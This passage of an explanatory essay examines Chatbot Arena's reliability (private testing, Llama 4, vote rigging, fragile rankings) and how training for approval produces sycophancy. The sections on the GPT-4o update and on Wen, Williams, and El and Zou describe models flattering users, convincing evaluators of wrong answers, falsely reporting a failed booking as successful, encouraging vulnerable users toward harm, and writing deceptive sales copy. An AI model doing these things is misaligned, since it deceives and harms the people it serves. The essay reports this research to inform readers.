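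The study describes private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. It said large companies submit more models because they build more. LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

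Both accounts can be partly right. LMArena had published rules on pre-release testing, but it also promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants. This suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear, and developers who didn't know they could test several variants could hardly benefit from being allowed to. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later included the promised statement. It also says that developers privately receive the rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes.

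Many of the study's authors, including its first author, Shivalika Singh, worked at Cohere, which matters when judging the comparison with that company. Some had submitted models to Arena, and they began the investigation after noticing that one, Aya Expanse, appeared in fewer battles than they expected. At least some of Cohere's private entries were part of the study's own experiments. Singh and colleagues disclose all of this. Their co-authors included researchers at Stanford, Princeton, MIT and other institutions, and they presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Still, they had an interest in showing that the leaderboard treated smaller companies unfairly, just as LMArena had an interest in defending it. The easiest findings to trust are those on which the two sides' numbers agree, such as the modest size of the luck effect.

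### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Its launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, a page on a software developer's blog, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. That score put the experimental version in second place, but the version people could download was a different one.

After users complained that Maverick performed much worse elsewhere, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests, but struggle with long-context tasks* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize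 for human preference". LMArena then added the public version, which ranked 32nd.

The gap of thirty places may be smaller than it sounds, since The Decoder notes that many models' scores were very close. Luck can't account for much of the gap, because choosing the best of 27 identical versions, each with 3,000 votes, would add only about 13 points. Length and formatting don't seem to explain all of it either. When LMArena turned on style control, a statistical correction for those two features, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth. Either voters liked other things that the correction doesn't cover, such as the tone, or the experimental version was also better in substance.

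Meta's answers did not address the main complaint, which was that it had advertised a score from a model it had not released. It told the news site The Verge that it experiments with many versions, including ones optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not explicitly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental", but that Meta had not said the result did not apply to the freely available model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and said that quality varied because other services were still adjusting their set-ups. That might explain some users' bad experiences.

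Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more direct admission. He told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* in January 2026. LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was critical of Meta's AI work in general, but his account fits what LMArena had already published.

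The voters may have judged the experimental model accurately by their own standards, but the ranking misled people who used it to choose the released version, which the voters had not seen. Arena's rules (2026) now require developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical.

### Training on the voters' questions

Developers also learn from battles what Arena's users ask. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends it. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers may see only public data or the 20% sample. Entering more versions brings in more prompts. When Singh and colleagues went from one private version to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

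"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the Chatbot Arena data and Google's 19.2%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, or 68 times as much as the leading academic and non-profit laboratories combined. LMArena objected that the study gave open models only 8.8% when the real figure was 40.9%. This is mostly a disagreement over labels, because the study counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from "open-weight" models (29.7%), which people can download but only under a more restrictive licence. The two add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

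To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on the 500 prompts of ArenaHard. They also tested each copy on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
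|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Most of the gain came from the first 30%, so a developer wouldn't need a huge share of the data to benefit. The exam scores fell slightly, which suggests that the models got better at Arena-style requests without becoming more knowledgeable. The gain may still have been useful, because a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure skills such as writing or following instructions.

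LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions scored by an LLM instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would rise on Arena. This is the strongest point in its reply, because LLM judges can differ greatly from people. If the Arena data included answers written by OpenAI models, some of the gain could be preference leakage, since the judge was also an OpenAI model. As of 2025, nobody had published a test of the same idea with live voters.

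Memorizing the questions probably explains little of the gain, because few of them recur. In a sample of prompts sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. A developer gains more from knowing the mix of requests, which is peculiar to the platform. One public set of 33,000 Arena conversations, for example, contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix also changes over time. Prompts in Russian rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a company with recent data can follow such shifts as they happen.

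### Uneven sampling and silent removal

Arena doesn't show all models equally often. Singh and colleagues found that a model from OpenAI and one from Google each took part in about 34% of the sampled battles on their busiest days, compared with 3.3% for a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. These figures are rough because the sample had only about 100 to 150 battles a day, but a tenfold difference is too large to be chance. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of them. Appearing more often makes a model's rating more precise and gives its developer more data, but it doesn't raise the rating.

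LMArena also retires old models, often without announcing it. It officially listed 47 as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models hardly appeared in any battles between early March and late April 2025. The combined rate of official and silent removal was modestly higher for fully open-source models (89%) and open-weight models (88%) than for proprietary ones (80%). LMArena has since promised to mark retired models clearly.

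Removing a model can distort the ratings of the models that remain. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each model's strength stays the same, but a model's results also depend on what users ask, which changes over time. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. When D stayed after users switched to the second kind, B often lost to it and B's rating fell. Removing D before the switch kept B's early wins in the data but prevented the later losses, which changed the order of all four models.

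A second problem arises if two groups of models are never compared with each other. The votes then contain no information about which group is stronger, so the formula can't place them on one scale. In another simulation, with few match-ups between seven models, the formula ranked the bottom four in the wrong order. The researchers chose the numbers in both simulations to make the problem visible. The simulations show that removing many models could make rankings unreliable, but not that this had already happened on Arena.

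### How few votes decide first place

Even if developers and Arena behave perfectly, a ranking can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes they would have to remove to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the ratings. The recalculation confirms every change they report, but the method can miss even smaller sets of votes that would also change the top model.

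On one set of Arena votes, removing two out of 57,477 was enough to make the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, swap places. The researchers repeated the test on other leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Judges | Votes removed to change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | People | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) |
| Arena, text | LLM | 9 of 49,938 (0.02%) |
| Arena, images | People | 28 of 29,845 (0.09%) |
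| Arena, web development | People | 18 of 10,501 (0.17%) |
| Arena, search | People | 61 of 24,469 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench | LLM | 40 of 2,400 (1.67%) |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 (2.74%) |

In the two decisive votes, one of the GPT-4 versions lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets count heavily because, in the Bradley-Terry model, a loss lowers a rating in proportion to how likely a win had been. A model that loses a battle it had a 90% chance of winning drops 1.8 times as far as it would after losing an even one. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may have clicked the wrong button.

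The result is less alarming than it seems, because the researchers searched for the most damaging votes, and removing two at random would almost never change anything. The top two models must also have been nearly level, so putting either one first was close to arbitrary. Arena's margins of error are meant to show such near-ties, but Huang and colleagues found leaderboards on which one model led alone even after allowing for the margins, and lost that position when they removed a small share of the votes.

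They attribute MT-bench's greater stability to its carefully written questions and expert judges. It also compares only six models, and a ranking is more stable when the gaps between neighbouring models are wide. Replacing people with an LLM judge made no consistent difference. For someone choosing a model, there is often no meaningful difference between first and second place.

### Coordinated voting

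People can deliberately change a model's ranking by adding votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated this with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, to avoid disturbing the real site. A few hundred new votes were enough to improve a model's rank, and the defences the researchers tried did not fully prevent the rigging.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested three kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes and 55 models:

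- **Strategic voting** raised some models by up to 20 places when the added votes amounted to about a tenth of the total. A rise of two or three places often took less than 2%.
- **Adding other models** to the leaderboard usually raised the chosen model by one to seven places. In the most extreme case, it went from 19th to 4th.
- **Choosing questions** that suit one model also changed the ranking, even when every vote was honest.

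Each method could raise a model by 15 to 20 places, and together they could raise one by up to 45. Adding models works for the same reason that adding a weak answer worked in the fasting-plan example. Fleisig and colleagues trace it to the same voting rule, the Borda count. The weakness therefore affects any leaderboard that uses the Bradley-Terry model and lets outsiders add votes, prompts or models, even if its operators are honest.

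Both studies used copies of old votes, so they show what the formula allows, not what anyone has done. A real attacker would also have to get past Arena's safeguards, which Singh and colleagues say include bot detection, a limit on votes per internet address and checks for suspicious users. Arena has since grown to 82 million votes, a tenth of which would be over 8 million. But that figure overstates the protection for new models, whose ratings may depend on only a few thousand votes.

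Careless voters can also shift a ranking. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

### Scoring models before people vote

Arena introduced AutoEval, a ranking based on a reward model, in July 2026. According to Arena, the system has a new model answer real prompts from the site that another model has already answered. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a fractional vote. Arena then puts these votes into its usual calculation, alongside the human votes for other models.

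The process takes less than an hour instead of days. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it when enough people have voted. To test the system, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. Its ranking correlated with the live one at above 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart on the live leaderboard, AutoEval ranked them in the same order over 90% of the time, and when the gap was more than 15 points, it always did. Arena also reports that the reward model predicts individual votes 8% to 10% more accurately than leading LLM judges such as GPT-5.

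These results show that AutoEval predicts people's votes well, but they don't show what happens when developers choose models by their AutoEval scores. Arena suggests using the system to pick the most promising candidates from a large pool before a live evaluation, which would let a developer compare many more versions than live voting allows. However, AutoEval is least reliable when ratings are close, as they are likely to be among versions of one model.

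A reward model's errors also differ in kind from those in human votes. A lucky run of human votes is mostly random, so fresh votes correct it. But a reward model that overrates a certain tone will do so in every version and on every prompt, so more of its votes won't help. Relying heavily on those votes to select a version therefore risks the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

The live votes that follow are an important safeguard, because they would expose a version that only the reward model rates highly. They wouldn't expose a version that exploits a weakness the reward model learned from the voters, such as a tolerance for confident errors.

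### Training on five million votes

In October 2026 Arena also used its votes to train models. Arena reports that its researchers trained FLUX.2-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, on 5 million of the site's pairwise votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. The model rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. The same method moved another image generator, Ideogram 4, above every publicly listed open-source model.

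The starting point seems to have been much lower. A different leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, ranked the original FLUX.2-dev 41st in mid-2026. The two sites have different voters and compare different models, so the improvement was not necessarily 39 places, but it was probably large. A high rank is also valuable to a company. Microsoft announced its new image generator in May 2026 under the headline *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (Microsoft AI, 2026).

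In 2025, LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had shown a gain from training on Arena data only with an LLM judge, not on the live leaderboard. In October, Arena reported such a gain on a live leaderboard. The result is for images, not text, and some of the improvement may come from the explicit criteria, but it supports the study's main concern that access to Arena's data helps a developer climb Arena's rankings. Who may train on the votes has become a question of fair competition, because Arena holds the data, ranks the models and sells evaluations to the companies that make them.

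There is a good case for calling the result progress. People on the live site preferred the new images to those of rival models, so the researchers did more than fool a reward model. Popular taste is also a more reasonable goal for pictures than for medical advice.

It could still be partly gaming. The training votes and the ranking votes come from users of the same site, so the model may have learned what this particular group likes, such as strong colours or a polished look, at the expense of other people's tastes. A pleasing picture can also leave out something the prompt asked for. The researchers added explicit criteria, which suggests that they did not want to rely on votes alone.

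Results from outside Arena would help to tell the two apart. If the trained model also does better with voters on other sites, and its pictures match their prompts better, most of the rise is real improvement. If the gain appears only on Arena, the training has mainly taught the model to win there, as training seemed to do for text in the ArenaHard experiment. Either way, a developer without access to the votes could build an equally good image generator and still rank lower.

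## What training for approval does to the people who use the models

When a model wins votes without getting better, its rank misleads people who choose it on that basis. If its developer also trains it for approval, the effects reach everyone who uses it. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

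### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs data had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

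The update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets. The company then gave it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. This trial was unlikely to expose the model's sycophancy, because it measured approval, and the new reward had favored responses that won approval. No required test measured sycophancy, and the safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users rather than well-meaning ones whose bad ideas the model might encourage.

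Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, April 28.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block a launch based on testers' judgment even when user trials look good. These promises address the problem more directly than a focus on long-term satisfaction does, because someone who depends on an agreeable chatbot may stay satisfied with it for a long time.

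OpenAI's accounts show that a sycophantic model passed a test of user approval. But OpenAI published no measurements that separate the effect of the thumbs data on sycophancy from that of the other changes.

### How approval turns into agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) had already found sycophancy in five chatbots that the public was using, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The models praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When the researchers answered a reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

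Sharma and colleagues tested whether human feedback rewards such behaviour, using the regression method that Li and colleagues later applied to Arena votes. They analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data, labelled for 23 properties. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was modest, since no property changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

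In another experiment, the researchers compared three responses to each of 266 common misconceptions. One gave a bare correction, one corrected the user and explained why, and one agreed with the user. The agreeing response was unusually persuasive because the researchers had selected it from 4,096 drafts. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored it above the bare correction 95% of the time. The model usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing response above the explained correction 45% of the time. People also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

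Using this reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. During reinforcement learning against the same reward model, however, the language model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains why the direction can vary. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model either agrees or corrects it. In an idealised version of training with a penalty for drift of strength λ,

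odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (M for agreeing answers / M for correcting answers)

Here M is the average of e^(reward/λ) over the model's original answers of each kind. Suppose the model originally agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, training with λ = 1 raises agreement to 40%, and stronger optimisation, with λ = 1/3, raises it to 83%. If corrections score one point more instead, training with λ = 1 lowers agreement to 8%. Training has little agreement to amplify if the model almost never agrees with a false belief to begin with.

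To find out how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took a set of prompts containing false beliefs and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

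The paper also derives the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts λ ln(M for agreeing answers / M for correcting answers) from the reward for agreeing with a false belief. In the example where agreement scores higher, the correction is one point. But to apply it, the developer needs a program that detects such agreement, even when it is only implied, and the model could learn to exploit the program's mistakes.

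### How much of the blame belongs to preferences

The same researchers suspect that votes favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. Arena collects votes this way. Results from a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), fit this idea. The study used a language model to rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

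In 12,759 Arena examples, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, a margin of 8.6 points. Some of this preference is harmless, since voters also favoured agreement with valid claims. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, the margin for the same kind of claim was −2.3 points. The two datasets differ in their prompts, instructions and participants, so the contrast doesn't prove that writing the prompt causes the difference, but it does show that people don't always prefer undeserved agreement.

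Much of a model's sycophancy may also arise before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. It used three benchmarks to measure how often a model dropped a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

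Before preference training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. After that stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. For one model, OLMo 3, the share of opinions it echoed rose most, from 81.8% to 93.5%, in a later stage that rewarded answers a program could verify. Rewarding correct answers to checkable questions evidently doesn't stop a model from agreeing with opinions that no program can check.

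The example answers complicate this result because many were written by larger models that had already gone through preference training and may have passed on a tendency to agree with users. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test this. They also found that, for all three models, the preferred answers in the training data scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. Preferences are therefore one source of sycophancy among several, and a developer who corrected only the preference data would probably leave much of the sycophancy in place.

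### Convincing people of wrong answers

Training for approval could also make a model better at defending its mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the text in front of them, and programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

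The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one built from Arena votes and one from human judgments of similar arguments. The programming model earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly wrote simple tests. The table gives the change in how often evaluators judged an output correct and how often they accepted a wrong one.

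| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

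These results depend on an unusual set-up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they call major bugs in the code. The software had cut the texts so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading questions were unanswerable, and the reward model was never given the texts. The reading model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

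Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the full texts and a newer model that reasoned step by step. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the gaming disappeared. They repeated only the version with the Arena reward model and used no human evaluators. When they shortened the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the shortened texts alone may not explain the original result.

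The human evaluations still show that people under time pressure can become worse at spotting errors as a model becomes more persuasive. The dispute is about whether ordinary training produces such a model. This is most likely when the judge can't check the answer, as with the reward model that had no access to the text. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a contract they haven't read can't easily check the answer either.

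### Learning which users to mislead

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what might happen if a developer trained a model on thumbs ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, on ratings from users simulated by language models.

In one scenario, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. Users tended to mark down replies that mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to use drugs or commit violence and rewarded it for supporting them, so the model learned to encourage them.

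The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. The model still learned to encourage them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It used hints about the users' characters to tell the two groups apart. Because the reward depends on how each user reacts, a model that can distinguish users can be rewarded both for helping the majority and for exploiting the minority.

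Average results would hide this behaviour, because 98% of conversations would look normal even if every vulnerable user received a harmful reply. The model that had learned to target the vulnerable 2% scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

Two remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the lies, but the model learned to discourage the trip instead, which is harder to catch because each reply looks like ordinary advice.

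Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, and they call one of their scenarios unrealistic. The experiment shows what behaviour training can produce when some users reward harm, but it doesn't measure how many real users do so. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which is still small by commercial standards.

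### Competing for sales, votes and attention

Companies may also train models to please people who never talk to the models, such as customers who read an advertisement. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. They gave the models real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles to work from, and told them to be truthful. For each source, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people each explained their thoughts and chose one. In the version of the training shown below, the model learned from the winning messages and the audience's comments.

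Another language model then checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training. The win rate is the trained model's percentage of the audience's choices against the original model, minus 50.

| Setting and measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** win rate above 50% | +0.5 points | +5.9 points |
| Misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
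| **Elections:** win rate above 50% | +3.0 points | +4.9 points |
| Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **Social media:** win rate above 50% | +7.5 points | +2.4 points |
| Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, represents a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. Llama's rate fell in the same test. The 6.3% gain in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which appear together in the paper's summary, come from different training methods. Most of the changes are small, but nine of the ten comparisons in the table show a change in the harmful direction, and small changes matter more when a company sends millions of messages.

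The audience was simulated, but El and Zou also showed some of Llama's product descriptions to real people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This confirms that the training made the descriptions more appealing, but it doesn't show that deception was the reason.

### Released models and their users

Sycophancy still varies widely among released models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta 3,298 messages from fictional users, written to tempt a model into agreeing when it shouldn't. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, all of which their developers have since replaced. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Some developers have therefore almost eliminated the behaviour on this test, so commercial training does not inevitably produce it.

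Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate for all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to information about the user and not just to extra text. This fits OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

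Without profiles, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% for the most open users. People least likely to question their own views may therefore get the least help doing so. The messages were deliberately difficult and the users fictional, so these rates don't estimate how often people encounter sycophancy in daily use.

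Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 *Science* article by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic AI reduced people's intentions to act for the benefit of others and promoted dependence. Other studies they cite found that sycophantic models misled beginners who were solving problems and made people's attitudes more extreme and overconfident. These findings hold whether or not preference training caused the sycophancy.

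The most serious claims concern people in crisis. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy followed a *New York Times* article about chatbot answers that sent people "spiraling". Yang and colleagues mention cases of reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, which led to lawsuits against OpenAI. The allegations in these lawsuits are not established findings. Even if a court found that a chatbot had contributed to a death, that would not settle whether training for approval had made the chatbot behave that way.

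### Whether users can judge for themselves

A defender of approval training can say that people want warmth and that adults can recognise flattery. Agreeing with a user is often right, and someone in distress may need support more than correction. OpenAI argued after the update that no single default personality could suit its 500 million weekly users, and it promised them more control over ChatGPT's behaviour. Some people had grown attached to GPT-4o and objected to losing it.

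Approval, like a vote, is weak evidence of an answer's quality when people can't see what the answer got wrong. Chatbot users are often worse placed to judge than voters, who compare two answers. Users usually see only one answer, so they can't compare it with a more candid one.

Ibrahim and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note. But warmth and accuracy don't have to conflict in every answer. The reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested, for example, usually scored a correction with an explanation above a persuasive answer that agreed with the user's mistake. Developers may be able to satisfy much of the demand for considerate answers without having the model endorse false beliefs.

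The user's judgment also can't protect other people. One benchmark that Yang and colleagues used describes personal disputes, some of them retold from the other person's side. A sycophantic model tells both people that they did nothing wrong. Each may like the answer and give it a thumbs-up, but neither rating measures how the answer harmed the other person.

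## Why unexplained preference goals are a safety risk

Li and colleagues wrote that training models towards preferences produces "less explainable and controllable models with potential safety risks". Their experiments did not test whether models trained this way were less safe. The statement combines three claims:

1. Developers don't know what their preference data rewards.
2. They can't tell which lesson a model has drawn from the data.
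3. They therefore discover failures only after people have started using the model.

### Putting the votes into words

A preference dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of choices, far more than anyone can read. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to compress such data into a short list of written principles. A language model is shown each pair of answers and the winner, then proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The software merges similar principles, checks how often each one picks the actual winner, and keeps the best few. A language model then tries to reproduce the choices using only this list.

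In one test, the researchers reversed the labels in a set of human preferences, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the winner. Without the principles, GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels. With principles drawn from 65 pairs, it matched 66% of the labels on 65 other pairs. With the original labels, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without the principles as with them. A good match on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that the principles capture the voters' reasons. The researchers call their list of principles "lossy" and non-unique, since a different list might reproduce the votes equally well.

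In *What's in My Human Feedback*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring differences between the two answers in each pair before asking a language model to name them. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learned to rebuild each difference from a set of 32 features, using about four per pair. For each feature, a language model read five pairs in which the feature was strong and described it in words. Another model applied the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers dropped descriptions that didn't match the feature. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

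Because the method describes the answers before it considers the votes, it can also show what a dataset cannot measure. For example, if both answers in every pair share a secular outlook, the votes contain no information about whether people like that outlook. In two of the seven datasets in the study, people received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. The answers in one differed mainly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the question, while those in the other differed in the advice and values they offered.

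The datasets also rewarded conflicting behaviour. On Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature. The clearest refusals were mostly justified responses to toxic requests, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Developers often mix such datasets, so a model may train on contradictory judgments without anyone choosing between them.

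On average, the described features improved on guessing by only 67% as much as a reward model did when predicting the same votes, leaving about a third of the reward model's improvement unexplained. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because their representation of the text was unlikely to capture correctness. We can therefore learn little from their results about how much voters care about factual errors.

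*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) builds a reward model from 20 "experts" that each specialise in a recognisable kind of request, such as advice on a personal problem. Its descriptions matched the model's behaviour better than those from Movva and colleagues' method, with an average score of 0.38 against 0.21. A perfect match would score 1, so even the better descriptions are rough.

### Using the descriptions to control a model

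Incomplete descriptions can still give developers more control. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 Arena examples in which voters had most clearly preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. They trained a small reward model on the altered data and tested whether it could pick the safe answer from four. Its accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Its results on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

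The researchers could make this correction because the description pointed to particular votes, but they tested only a reward model, so it is unclear how much safer a chatbot trained with it would be. Someone also had to decide that these voters were wrong. That judgment is easy to defend when the request is for help with a crime, but harder when adults want fiction that a cautious model won't write.

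Applying the same correction to Arena's rankings changed the scores of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can therefore lower its Arena rank by many places.

Describing preferences also lets a developer follow some and not others. In one dataset, most people preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Movva and colleagues learned this one preference from up to 16 conversations per person, which slightly improved their predictions of that person's later choices. A developer could use this method to adapt a chatbot's layout, but not its politics, to each user. Descriptions can also improve LLM judges. When Oh and colleagues told judges which factors they weighed differently from people, the judges became more accurate at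 choosing between summaries.

### What a judge's verdict leaves out

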